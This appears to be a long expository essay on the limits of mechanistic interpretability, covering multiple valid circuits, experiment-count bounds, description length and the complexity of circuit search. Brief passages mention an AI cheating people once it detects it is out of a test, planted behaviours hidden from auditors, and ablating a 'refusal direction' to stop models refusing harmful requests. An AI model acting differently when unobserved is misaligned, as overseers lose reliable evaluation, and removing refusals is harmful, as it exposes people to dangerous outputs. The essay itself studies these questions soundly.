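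Even with full access to a network, researchers have mostly found several causal descriptions rather than one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives two reasons. The first is underspecification, which means that many explanations fit the same data. It mainly affects probes and other methods that only read activations, and researchers can reduce it by allowing fewer kinds of explanation. The second is overdetermination, which means that the network contains several mechanisms that would each produce the behaviour alone. For example, two units might both detect cats, and the network might answer "cat" if either is active. Ablating one unit then doesn't change the answer, and a description that mentions only one is incomplete rather than false. Researchers could detect this by ablating both units at once.

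### Every circuit in a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to compute logical functions such as XOR. The networks were small enough for them to check every candidate description. They then tried two strategies that researchers use on larger models. In "where-then-what", researchers find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what it computes. In "what-then-where", they start with a possible algorithm and look for internal states that match its variables, as in the tests of causal abstraction described earlier.

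Both strategies gave many answers for a network that computes XOR. The first yielded 85 different circuits that reproduced the output perfectly, each with about 536 possible interpretations on average, or some 45,000 in total. The second, which starts from candidate algorithms, yielded 159 ways to match an algorithm to the network's internal states.

A circuit can have several logical interpretations because activations are numbers, while logic has only true and false. Suppose a unit adds two bits, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. The unit computes "x1 or x2" if we count any value above 0.5 as true, and "x1 and x2" if we count only values above 1.5 as true.

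The counts probably exaggerate the disagreement, since many of these descriptions may be compatible. When x1 is always larger than x2, H1 and its connections form a circuit in the six-weight network, but so does the whole network, which contains them. Descriptions can also differ only in level of detail. "It computes the absolute difference" and "it adds two quantities, one of which is always zero" are both true of the six-weight network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that interpretations can't be unique, because each depends on a chosen level of abstraction.

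However, Méloux and colleagues also found that different algorithms could match the same network, and this finding is harder to dismiss. They conclude that more than one explanation can meet the field's usual criteria, and they leave open whether this matters. Someone who wants to predict and control a network might accept any description that lets them do so, but anyone who thinks that understanding requires a unique explanation would need stricter criteria.

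### Several circuits in one language model

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the name that appears only once. The team searched for a set of connections that could do this with every other connection carrying zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set.

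The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both always ranked the right name higher. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of the connections in either circuit. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, though two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

Across 20 such searches, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in every circuit. Those 11 alone gave the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time, and three of them alone did so 86.7 per cent of the time. Removing those three from the circuits already found reduced their average accuracy to 52.3 per cent, barely better than guessing between two names. When the team excluded the three from a new search, it found no circuit that was right more than 80 per cent of the time. So the circuits seem to have shared a small core, while their other connections varied from search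 to search.

The team nevertheless denies that the core is essential. The test sentences come in two forms, depending on which name comes first, and the search found accurate circuits for each form on its own that used none of the three connections. Removing any one of the three from the full model also left its accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, although removing any two reduced it to about 31 per cent. The core therefore looks necessary for a circuit that covers both forms, but not for one that covers a single form.

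Stricter criteria also made the circuits more alike. With another search method, the least similar pair overlapped by 6 per cent when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and by 34 per cent when they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested alternatives more exhaustively, but within small groups of units. It follows a demonstration by Goodfire in which removing 18 units made a language model answer a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz wrote similar two-step questions for three models with 1 to 2 billion weights. For each question, he selected 12 units and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone, such as who the film's main character is. The models then ranked the first step's answer above the second's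 in 28 of 32 cases.

A group of 12 units has 4,096 subsets, and Yavuz tested them all. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no units in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's confidence in its original answer was lower, and in 4 of the 13 where it was higher. He chose the cutoff between lower and higher confidence after seeing some of the results, so the connection with confidence needs a new test.

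### How many experiments does a claim need?

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask in *Same behavior, different mechanism* whether a finite number of experiments can establish a particular claim about a mechanism, even if a full description remains impossible. The paper is a November 2026 preprint, so other researchers have had little time to check its proofs or repeat its experiments.

Consider the claim that swapping a certain set of attention heads changes the answer in more than 90 per cent of interchange interventions. Some possible mechanisms would make this claim false. An experiment provides evidence against such a rival to the extent that its result is more probable under the actual mechanism. The information distance, D*, is the average evidence per trial against the rival that is hardest to rule out:

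D* = max over w of [ min over θ′ of Σₐ wₐ · KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′)) ]

Here θ is the actual mechanism, and θ′ is any mechanism that would falsify the claim. Each a is a kind of experiment, wₐ is the share of trials the researcher devotes to it, and Pₐ gives the probabilities of its possible results. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average natural logarithm of how many times more probable the result is under θ than under θ′. The researcher chooses the shares that make the smallest total as large as possible.

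Suppose the researcher accepts a probability α of asserting the claim if it is false. The evidence then has to reach log(1/α), and each trial adds D* on average, so a test that is sure to confirm a true claim needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average. For α = 0.05, log(1/α) is about 3, which corresponds to odds of 20 to 1. If D* is 0.1, the researcher needs at least about 30 trials on average. If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough, because the results cannot distinguish the actual mechanism from the rivals that would falsify the claim. He and colleagues also prove that a researcher who knows nothing about the mechanism beforehand can approach this minimum average number of trials as α becomes very small.

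The number of trials needed depends heavily on how close the claim is to being false. If swapping the heads works 97.5 per cent of the time, the rival hypothesis that is hardest to rule out is that it works 90 per cent of the time. D* is then 0.975·ln(0.975/0.9) + 0.025·ln(0.025/0.1), or about 0.043, and the minimum is about 69 trials. If swapping works 90.5 per cent of the time, D* falls to about 0.00014 and the minimum rises to roughly 21,000. The team's test needed medians of 391 and 93,916 interventions on two versions of GPT-2 with about these success rates, which is four to six times the minimum.

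### What outputs and partial recordings leave open

Two systems can behave identically while D* is zero for a claim about their internal workings. He and colleagues constructed such a pair, each with four units that are either on or off. The first is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it and is right 69.7 per cent of the time. After two steps, the output matches the input with probability 0.697² + 0.303² = 0.578, because two errors cancel out. The second is recurrent, meaning that signals travel in loops, and each unit reads the other three. Its output after two steps matches the input with the same probability.

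The systems differ in integrated information, which measures how much of a system's influence on its own past and future states would be lost by cutting it into parts in the least damaging way. It is 0.28 bits for the recurrent system and zero for the chain. Integrated information theory controversially identifies this quantity with consciousness, but the preprint uses it only as a difficult test for a theory of measurement. An experimenter who sets the input and reads the output two steps later can never tell which system has the higher value. If they also record one unit between input and output, they can reach odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

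The outputs match only at that delay, so reading them after one or three steps would also distinguish the systems. But the team proves that, for any recurrent network of this kind and any chosen delay, some network without loops gives the same outputs at that delay.

Leaving one unit unrecorded can make integrated information almost completely undetermined. Suppose an experimenter sets the state of the four-unit recurrent system, runs it for one step and records three units. The fourth unit's reliability does not affect the other three during that step, so in one example the recordings are compatible with any integrated information from 0 to 1.13 bits. The maximum for any four-unit system is 1.21 bits. More trials of the same kind would not narrow the range, though recording a second step would help.

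With two unrecorded units, longer recordings may not be enough. In the preprint, each unit has a fidelity, which is 1 if the unit is perfectly reliable and 0 if it ignores its inputs. In a five-unit example, recordings of any length reveal only the product of the two hidden fidelities, just as measurements at the ends of the sealed box reveal only the product of the two amplifications. Fidelities of 0.8 and 0.4 look the same as 0.5 and 0.64. The experimenter can tell these cases apart by setting one of the hidden units by hand, even once.

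People with full access don't face these limits, but an auditor with grey-box access might.

### Equal accuracy, different circuits

He and colleagues then trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to report whether the number of ones so far in a sequence was odd or even. All 30 reached 100 per cent accuracy. The team ran interchange interventions on every set of hidden units to find the smallest set that carried the answer more than 90 per cent of the time. This set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

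They did the same for attention heads in the original GPT-2 and in five models of the same design that differ from one another only in their random training seed. The task was again to name the person who appears only once, and all six models were at least 98.9 per cent accurate.

| Model | Success with best two heads | Success with best three heads | Heads needed to exceed 90% | Heads needed to exceed 95% |
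|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

The size of a circuit can thus depend on small differences around an arbitrary threshold, and it can change during training. In the second half of training for seed 21, the number of heads needed to exceed a 95 per cent success rate rose from two to three and fell back to two, while the success rate of the best pair stayed between 93.7 and 96.3 per cent.

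The circuits of the five seed models may also be more alike than they first appear. In four of them, the best pair has one head in layer 8 and one in layer 10, and in the fifth the heads are in layers 8 and 9. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so these pairs could be versions of much the same mechanism.

In each of the five models, the smallest circuit was unique: of 10,296 possible pairs of heads, exactly one exceeded 90 per cent. This is compatible with the many circuits that Chen and colleagues found in the original GPT-2, because the two teams asked different questions. Chen and colleagues accepted any sufficiently small set of connections that could do the task alone, whereas He and colleagues wanted the fewest heads that would change the answer when swapped at the last word of the prompt. The answer to this narrower question doesn't include how earlier parts of the model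 work out which name is repeated.

### Claims registered in advance

In their final experiments, He and colleagues audited claims about seven larger language models, with 0.36 to 7.6 billion weights. The tasks were naming the right person, recalling capital cities and answering multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, they searched for small sets of heads and estimated the sets' success rates in a pilot study. They wrote down claims of the form "at most k heads are enough to exceed this success rate", each with a predicted number of interventions, and then tested the claims on new prompts.

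They certified 220 of the 223 claims they audited, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. The number of interventions was within the predicted range for 89 per cent of the certified claims. All three failures involved the smallest model and a threshold of 98 per cent. In these cases, the sets that were tested most often succeeded between 98.04 and 98.10 per cent of the time, and they used up their budget of 200,000 interventions on each claim before they could be sure.

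The team registered only claims that the pilot study already supported, so the high success rate does not show that researchers' claims about circuits are usually right. It is better evidence that the team can predict the resources a test will need and control its errors. When the team instead estimated success rates from 100 prompts and judged claims directly from those estimates, it accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38 per cent of the time.

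A researcher can show that three heads are enough by finding one set of three that works, but showing that three is the minimum also requires ruling out every single head and every pair. Testing all the pairs in one model took about 110,000 to 330,000 interventions. Together, the two kinds of result established an exact minimum in 6 of the 16 combinations of model and task. For recalling capitals, the minimum was two heads in a model with 1.5 billion weights, but three in both a smaller and a larger model from the same family.

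### Does it matter if several descriptions fit?

These results are a problem for anyone who hopes to find the one true algorithm inside a network, an aim that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes to much of the field. Chen and colleagues still hold that the circuits researchers find are real and causally relevant, but that each is one of many ways to account for the behaviour.

The evidence supports this more moderate view. If two descriptions predict different outputs for the same change to the activations, a researcher can make that change and reject at least one of them. Stricter criteria also reduced the disagreement between circuits in GPT-2, and the smallest pair of heads was unique in all five seed models. But the results do show that researchers can't infer, as they often do, that a network uses a particular circuit to produce a behaviour just because that circuit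 can produce it.

Another response is that having several descriptions is harmless as long as they make the same predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* leans towards this view, since it treats explanations as models useful for prediction and control. But it warns that explanations which fit the existing data equally well can make different predictions about new cases. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that language models use different circuits for differently worded versions of the same task, so if two descriptions agree on one wording, that is weak evidence that they will agree on another.

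The predictions must also cover the interventions that somebody plans to make. Suppose a developer wants to stop a behaviour and finds a circuit that is sufficient to produce it. If the model has a second such circuit, removing the first will not stop the behaviour. Two researchers who each knew about only one circuit could agree on every normal run and both be wrong about the effect of removing theirs. This is a practical concern because Yavuz found non-overlapping sets of units that could each change the answer in more than half of the cases.

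Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to make narrower claims and to state what those claims assume. Researchers who patch activations, for example, should say they assume that the patch does not activate a previously inactive parallel pathway. They should also test at least one of their assumptions and explain how their conclusions would change if the assumptions were false. None of the ten interpretability papers Lin and Liu examined had a section on such assumptions, and five treated a score, such as faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without distinguishing the two. Lin and Liu chose these papers themselves, and only one person classified them. Two people classified the papers in a larger audit of 30, but they relied on titles and abstracts, so the audit reveals little about the full papers.

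There is better evidence that broad claims can mislead. In another experiment, Yavuz found 12 units whose removal weakened a model's preference for the right capital city by 27 per cent, while removing 12 random units did almost nothing. The effect carried over to new questions. But the units probably do not store facts about capitals, because replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The activations were nearly the same for every question. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reports a similar problem with whole circuits. Ablating the circuit for one task reduced accuracy on that task about as much as ablating the circuit for a different task.

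Narrow claims are easier to establish, but they explain less. In a preprint, He and colleagues tested whether removing some direction from a model's activations would stop it from refusing more than 90 per cent of harmful requests. They certified this claim in five models, using 120 to 200 interventions each. After they removed the direction, the models refused at most 1.4 per cent of such requests, compared with 65 to 91 per cent before. The test certifies that at least one direction has this effect, but there may be others, so it does not establish the preprint's conclusion that the refusals depend on one direction. An auditor could use the result to predict the effect of removing that direction, but not to explain why the model refuses one request and answers another.

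## Can the description be short, and can it be found?

A claim about two attention heads or one direction is short partly because it covers so little. Someone who wants to describe everything a network does, or even one behaviour in full, also has to ask how short the description could be and how much work it would take to find.

### Most functions have no short description

An object's description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A million alternating zeros and ones have a short description, because one line of code can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list itself.

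Most functions, like the coin tosses, have no description much shorter than their table. A function that turns 20 bits into a yes or a no has a table with N = 2²⁰ rows, or about a million, and one output bit in each, so there are 2ᴺ such functions. There are fewer than 2ᴺ⁻²⁰ programs shorter than N − 20 bits, and each describes at most one function. So fewer than one function in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than its table. One exception is the function that outputs yes when the number of ones in the input is odd.

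The choice of programming language changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. A more serious difficulty is that no program can find the shortest description of every object (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025, *How much do language models memorize?*). Although finding a short description proves that one exists, failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists.

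If training picked functions at random, the resulting network would almost certainly have no short description. The reason for optimism is that training strongly favours the few functions that do.

### Does generalisation imply simplicity?

The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq argued in a 2023 debate with Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, published as *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, that the algorithm inside a network must have a description shorter than the list of weights. Networks often have more weights than training examples, yet still do well on new examples. Bushnaq argues that a function that fits both its training data and new data must be simple in some sense.

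Bushnaq contrasts GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, with a polynomial of degree 175 billion. The polynomial could fit the training data but would do terribly on anything else. For example, the line y = x and the curve y = x + 10x(x − 1)(x − 2) both pass through the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), but at x = 3 the line gives 3 and the curve gives 63. He regards the giant polynomial as little more than a lookup table, with no description shorter than the full list of its coefficients.

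He also appeals to singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that measures how complex a trained model is. An older formula, the Bayesian information criterion, penalises a model for each parameter. It assumes that every parameter setting gives a different function, which is false for networks. In the six-weight network, as shown earlier, rescaling the weights into and out of H1 can leave every output unchanged, and the same is true of H2. The settings that compute the absolute difference therefore form a two-dimensional surface, and on Bushnaq's account the network counts as having four parameters rather than six. He says training finds solutions far less complex than the number of weights suggests.

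The comparison between weights and examples is weaker for recent language models. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion weights that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. If each token counts as an example, the data outnumber the weights by almost 2,000 to one, so good performance on new text doesn't show that the algorithm is shorter than the weights. The argument must then rest mainly on singular learning theory. Good performance on new examples is also little evidence of how a network handles rare inputs. It might follow a simple rule almost everywhere and an arbitrary list of exceptions elsewhere, and an ordinary test would probably miss the exceptions.

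Segerie called this one of the best arguments he had heard for the feasibility of interpretability, but objected that people may not be able to understand a short description. A commenter added that if a model with a trillion weights effectively had only 100 million parameters, that would still be far too many for anyone to comprehend. Bushnaq admits to a "leap of faith" in assuming that the short description also looks like an algorithm that somebody could run step by step. He expects some of these algorithms to be new to people, as the fast Fourier transform (a quick way to split a signal into frequencies) once was. The Principle of Explanatory Optimism is a conjecture about whether people could learn them.

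### Memorised facts set a minimum length

Segerie also suggested that a chess network might memorise endgames, as strong players do, in which case there would be no short description of how it plays them. Bushnaq agreed that networks store some data this way, but thinks researchers can set it aside as a database, like the names in a telephone directory. The database still counts towards the length of a complete description.

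Morris and colleagues measured how large such a store can be. They trained small GPT-2-style models on random sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. Because the tokens are random, a model can predict them only by memorising them. The team then calculated how many bits the trained model's predictions would save in encoding the sequences. This saving grew with the amount of data until it reached a limit of about 3.6 bits per weight.

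The number of bits a model saves in encoding random data sets a minimum length for any complete description of the model. Suppose the data contain 1,000 random bits, and someone with the model needs only 400 bits to reconstruct them. A description that gave the same predictions in fewer than 600 bits would, together with those 400, encode the data in fewer than 1,000 bits, which is almost always impossible for random data.

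A model the size of GPT-2 small has 123.7 million weights. If it had memorised as much random data as it could, at 3.6 bits per weight, its shortest description would take about 445 million bits, or 56 megabytes. As plain text, that would fill roughly a hundred novels. The weights themselves take up 247 megabytes at 16 bits each, so the description could be at most four or five times shorter than the weights.

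This figure involves some extrapolation, because the models in the random-data experiment had at most about 20 million weights. Other methods give different values. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of around 2 bits per weight, which would put the minimum at about 31 megabytes. More importantly, nobody trains a useful model on random tokens. When the team used real text, models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With still more text, they memorised less of it and began to predict new text better. One possible explanation in the paper is that a full model has to save space by sharing information between examples. This fits Bushnaq's view that generalisation and compression go together.

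The 56 megabytes are therefore not a minimum for GPT-2 itself. However, the amount a model memorises from real text isn't a complete measure of its arbitrary content either. Morris and colleagues count something as memorised only if a reference model, trained on much more text, couldn't have predicted it equally well. By this measure, common facts, such as that clowns hold balloons, mostly count as generalisation. If Lillicrap and Kording are right that such facts follow from no general principle, they still add to the length of a complete description.

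AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the search for detailed explanations will probably fail because models are so large. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, and its behaviour is unlikely, on this view, to be reducible to a paragraph. If it were, developers could presumably have built a much smaller model to begin with. The commentary adds that a compressed account leaves out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

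This is a strong objection to a one-paragraph account of a whole model, but few uses require one. Engineers work with manuals and programs that nobody holds in their head, and they look up the part they need. The worry about unusual cases is harder to answer, because a description with a small average error can still be wrong about those cases.

### When prediction has no shortcut

A short description may not help much in predicting what a system will do. For example, suppose each cell in a row contains 0 or 1, and at every step a cell's new value is its left neighbour XOR (itself OR its right neighbour). A single 1 among zeros becomes 111, then 11001, and the pattern soon looks random. The rule fits on one line, but nobody has found a much faster way to work out a distant row than computing the rows before it.

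Systems without such a shortcut are called computationally irreducible. Stephen Wolfram developed the concept, and his *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* links it to how networks learn. Peter Park (2022), in *The limited upside of interpretability*, uses it to argue against relying on interpretability for safety. He starts from work in ecology. Astronomers can predict the Earth's position millions of years ahead without simulating every moment in between, but ecologists often cannot predict a forest's future this way, because the species interact in complicated ways and create new conditions for one another. Park thinks advanced AI systems will probably resemble forests in this respect. If so, the most efficient way to learn what an AI will do in some environment is to run it there. Better access to its internals might speed up research moderately but would not remove this obstacle.

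Park supports this with analogies rather than a proof about networks. He points to the Human Brain Project, which tried to simulate a brain in detail and, he thinks, failed because brains are irreducible. But the project had other problems, including the difficulty of observing brains, which does not arise for networks. His argument also applies much better to an agent acting in the world than to a single forward pass. Anyone with full access can run a forward pass as often as they like, so it matters little if there is no shortcut to predicting the result. They can't do the same for an agent that acts for months, because nobody can replay its future environment in advance.

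Irreducibility also doesn't rule out explanation. The ecologists Park quotes say people can often explain a complex ecosystem's behaviour in hindsight by tracing the interactions that led to it. An investigator may be able to do the same for something an AI did yesterday.

Park himself accepts that a simplified model can make reliable predictions if their scope is limited. For example, biologists can explain why most sexually reproducing species have about equal numbers of male and female offspring, although they cannot predict most other traits as precisely. He thinks the useful simplified models of AI will come from fields such as game theory rather than the study of circuits.

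In a comment on the essay, Erik Jenner replied that details of a network's internals could support simplified predictions too. Nobody can predict every move of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, but a person who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Similarly, researchers might find a computation that checks whether an AI is still in a test environment, change its result, and see the AI start to cheat people. Jenner called this example unrealistically optimistic, but said that nothing in Park's argument excludes it. He seems right, because irreducibility rules out a shortcut to predicting everything a system will do, and an auditor usually has a narrower question. An approximate description of a limited domain can answer that question if the auditor knows how large the errors may be and where the domain ends.

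### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Even if a short description exists, someone has to find it. Each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads can be in or out of a circuit, which gives 2¹⁴⁴ possible sets, or about 2 × 10⁴³. Testing them all at a billion per second would take around 7 × 10²⁶ years. This doesn't prove that the search is hard, because an algorithm may not need to test every set. A list of 144 names has far more possible orders, yet a computer can sort it alphabetically in an instant without trying them all.

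Removing components one at a time avoids trying every set, but it can miss a smaller set that gives the same output. Suppose the output is A + B − C, and all three units equal 1 on some input, so the output is 1. Removing A or B changes it to 0, and removing C changes it to 2. A search that keeps every unit whose removal changes the output would therefore keep all three, although A alone gives the same output.

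Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, asked whether finding a small circuit is tractable. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, with circuits made of units rather than attention heads. The circuit must match the network's output on a single input in one version of the problem, and on every possible input in the other.

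They proved that both versions are NP-hard. A tractable method for either would also solve a huge class of other problems. People have looked for tractable methods for those problems for decades, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof translates one of these problems, finding a group of people who all know one another, into a question about circuits. If Ann, Bob and Cem all know one another and Dee knows only Ann, the translation turns these four people and the four pairs who know each other into a network of 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 units. The network has a working circuit of at most eight units exactly when three of the people all know one another. A fast way to find small circuits would therefore also find such groups quickly, however many people there were.

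Limiting the search to very small circuits does not solve the problem. Testing every set of ten units takes about 1,000 times as much work when the network doubles in size, and this factor grows with the size of the circuit. Adolfi and colleagues proved, assuming another widely held conjecture, that no method can keep the factor the same for circuits of every size, even for networks with few inputs and outputs and small weights.

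Accepting a circuit slightly larger than the smallest one doesn't help much either. No tractable method can guarantee to come within whatever percentage of the smallest size the user chooses, or within a fixed number of units of it, such as 50. Randomised methods that are right with high probability also fail, again under standard conjectures. These proofs don't rule out a tractable method that always stays within some fixed multiple of the smallest size.

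In a second paper, *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), the same team studied a wider range of questions and found that some of the more modest ones are tractable.

| What somebody wants to find or check | Is it tractable for every network? |
|---|---|
| The smallest circuit that gives the right output | No |
| The smallest set of units to ablate or patch for a given effect | No |
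| Whether the output survives the removal of any few units from a chosen group | Only if the group is small |
| A circuit that works, with one unit whose removal breaks it | Yes |
| A unit that is strongly active on every input in one list and on none in another | Yes |

A researcher can answer the question about a chosen group if the group is small enough to test all its subsets. Yavuz could do this for 12 units, but 40 units have about a trillion subsets.

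A researcher can use binary search to find a working circuit and one unit that it needs. If the units were removed one at a time, in any order, the circuit would work at the start, with every unit present, and fail at the end, with none. At some point, removing one unit must therefore break a working circuit. The researcher can find such a point by testing the middle of the list, keeping whichever half begins with a working circuit and ends with a broken one, and repeating this. For 1,000 units, that takes about ten tests. The resulting circuit can be much larger than necessary. In the example with A, B and C, the researcher could end up with all three units and correctly conclude that removing A breaks the circuit, without learning that A alone would have been enough.

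### Worst cases and trained networks

The negative results all concern the worst case, showing that no tractable method works for every network. The proofs rely on networks whose weights Adolfi and colleagues chose to encode a hard problem, and training might rarely or never produce such networks. People routinely solve large scheduling problems that are NP-hard in general, because the cases that come up in practice have a helpful structure.

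Trained networks may have such structure too. If Bushnaq is right that they compute comparatively simple functions, a search method might exploit this, although an object with a short description can still be hard to search. Chen and colleagues provide some practical evidence that such a search can work, having found working circuits in GPT-2 without trying every set of connections. But finding a working circuit is easier than proving that no smaller one works, and nobody has shown that these circuits are close to the minimum size.

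Adolfi and colleagues conclude that being able to observe and change everything in a network doesn't by itself make questions about it efficient to answer, and that researchers should look for tractable methods by using what is known about networks' structure or by restricting their design. *Interpretability requires interaction and integration of complexity-theoretic and experimental efforts* argues that the field has only a minimal base of theory and experiment, and that the two should guide each other. For instance, the proofs do not settle how the work needed to find the smallest circuit grows with the size of trained networks, but an experiment could measure this.

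Worst cases matter more if whoever set the weights wanted to hide something, because they can choose a hard case on purpose. Cryptographic results show that even an auditor with full access to a network may be unable to efficiently find every behaviour someone has planted in it.

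## Have any networks been described completely?

Researchers have described a few trained networks completely or almost completely, but the descriptions that pass the strictest tests are of tiny networks. The clearest case is a network with ten weights. Researchers have also explained much larger networks that add numbers, but a later paper found a step missing from some explanations that had seemed complete.

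### Addition on a circle

Modular addition works like a clock, where ten o'clock plus three hours is one o'clock. Adding a and b with a modulus of P gives the remainder after dividing a + b by P. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with about 227,000 weights to add numbers from 0 to 112 with a modulus of 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these and failed on the rest, but after about 10,000 passes through the training data it began to get nearly all the other pairs right. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

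The team found that the network turns addition into rotation, in four steps:

1. It converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb). Here w = 2πk/P, and the whole number k is called the frequency.
2. It multiplies these values together to get cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
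4. The answer with the highest score wins.

With a modulus of 5 and k = 1, each number is 72° further round the circle than the last. The numbers a = 3 and b = 4 lie at 216° and 288°, and their cosines and sines are (−0.81, −0.59) and (0.31, −0.95). The products in step 2 give (−0.81, 0.59), the point at 144°, where the number 2 lies. The scores are as follows.

| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
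|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(w(7 − c)) | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

With a modulus of 113, any single frequency gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one, so the network adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The right answer scores 1 at each frequency. An answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 at frequency 14, for example, but −0.990 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies count equally, that answer's total is 1.40, compared with 5 for the right answer.

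### The evidence for the circle

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that activations throughout the network rise and fall regularly as a or b increases. They then found that ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, account for almost all of the weights from the 512 hidden units to the scores. Along each direction, cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explains between 93 and 98 per cent of the variation in the units' activations.

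The team also intervened on the network, replacing the activations of 433 hidden units with simple formulas in sines and cosines of a single frequency. This raised the network's loss (the measure of error that training reduces) by only 3 per cent. Removing the ten directions made the network perform worse than random guessing. Keeping only the five frequencies in the scores cut the loss by 70 per cent.

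That last result supports the claim that the network gets its answers from the five frequencies. It also means that the description is incomplete, because an exact description would have reproduced the network's loss, not improved on it. The omitted part makes the network slightly less confident in right answers.

The description could explain grokking. The team tracked how well the network would do during training if they kept only the five frequencies. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training answers. Over the next 8,000, it built the rotation algorithm, but nobody could have seen this from its answers alone, because its loss on both training pairs and new pairs hardly changed. Performance on new pairs jumped only afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers.

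### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this algorithm the Clock and found that a small change to the architecture produces a different one. They held the attention pattern constant, whereas the Clock needs it to vary in order to multiply. The altered network still placed numbers on a circle, but it took the midpoint between them. For 3 and 4 with a modulus of 5, the midpoint lies at 252°, 0.81 of the way from the centre to the edge. The hidden units double the angle to 504°, the same direction as 144°, so the answer is again 2. Zhong and colleagues named this algorithm the Pizza because the midpoints for each answer fall in a pair of opposite slices.

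The two algorithms give the same answers but different scores. A Pizza score is the Clock score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. The right answer scores 0.81 for 3 + 4 but only 0.31 for 0 + 2, because 0 and 2 are further apart on the circle. If two numbers lie almost opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre and all the scores are near zero. When the team kept only one circle, the altered network failed completely for certain differences between a and b, while the accuracy of the ordinary network did not depend on the difference. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the altered network's scores, and the Clock formula 75 per cent.

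Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained, with various widths and attention settings, arranged the numbers in circles. For transformers with two to four layers, the figure was between 6 and 12 per cent. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or complicated curves. The test for a circle was strict and may have excluded some arrangements that were nearly circular. The team left the other algorithms for later work.

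### What the hidden units do

Neither team explained how the hidden units do their part. Zhong and colleagues ran every input and found from the results that the units double the angle. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues found a mechanism in Pizza networks with a modulus of 59.

Each hidden unit has a main frequency and its own angle φ. Apart from a common scale factor, it computes ReLU(cos(s + φ)), where s = w(a + b)/2 is the direction of the midpoint. It then adds this value to the score of each answer c with a weight of cos(wc + 2φ). The units' angles are spread roughly evenly round the circle, so adding up their contributions is like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one for each unit. The exact area is

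∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

with φ running once round the circle. The doubling comes from the factor of 2 in the output weights. Starting a full circle from a different point doesn't change the area, so the result can depend only on wc − 2s, which is w(c − a − b).

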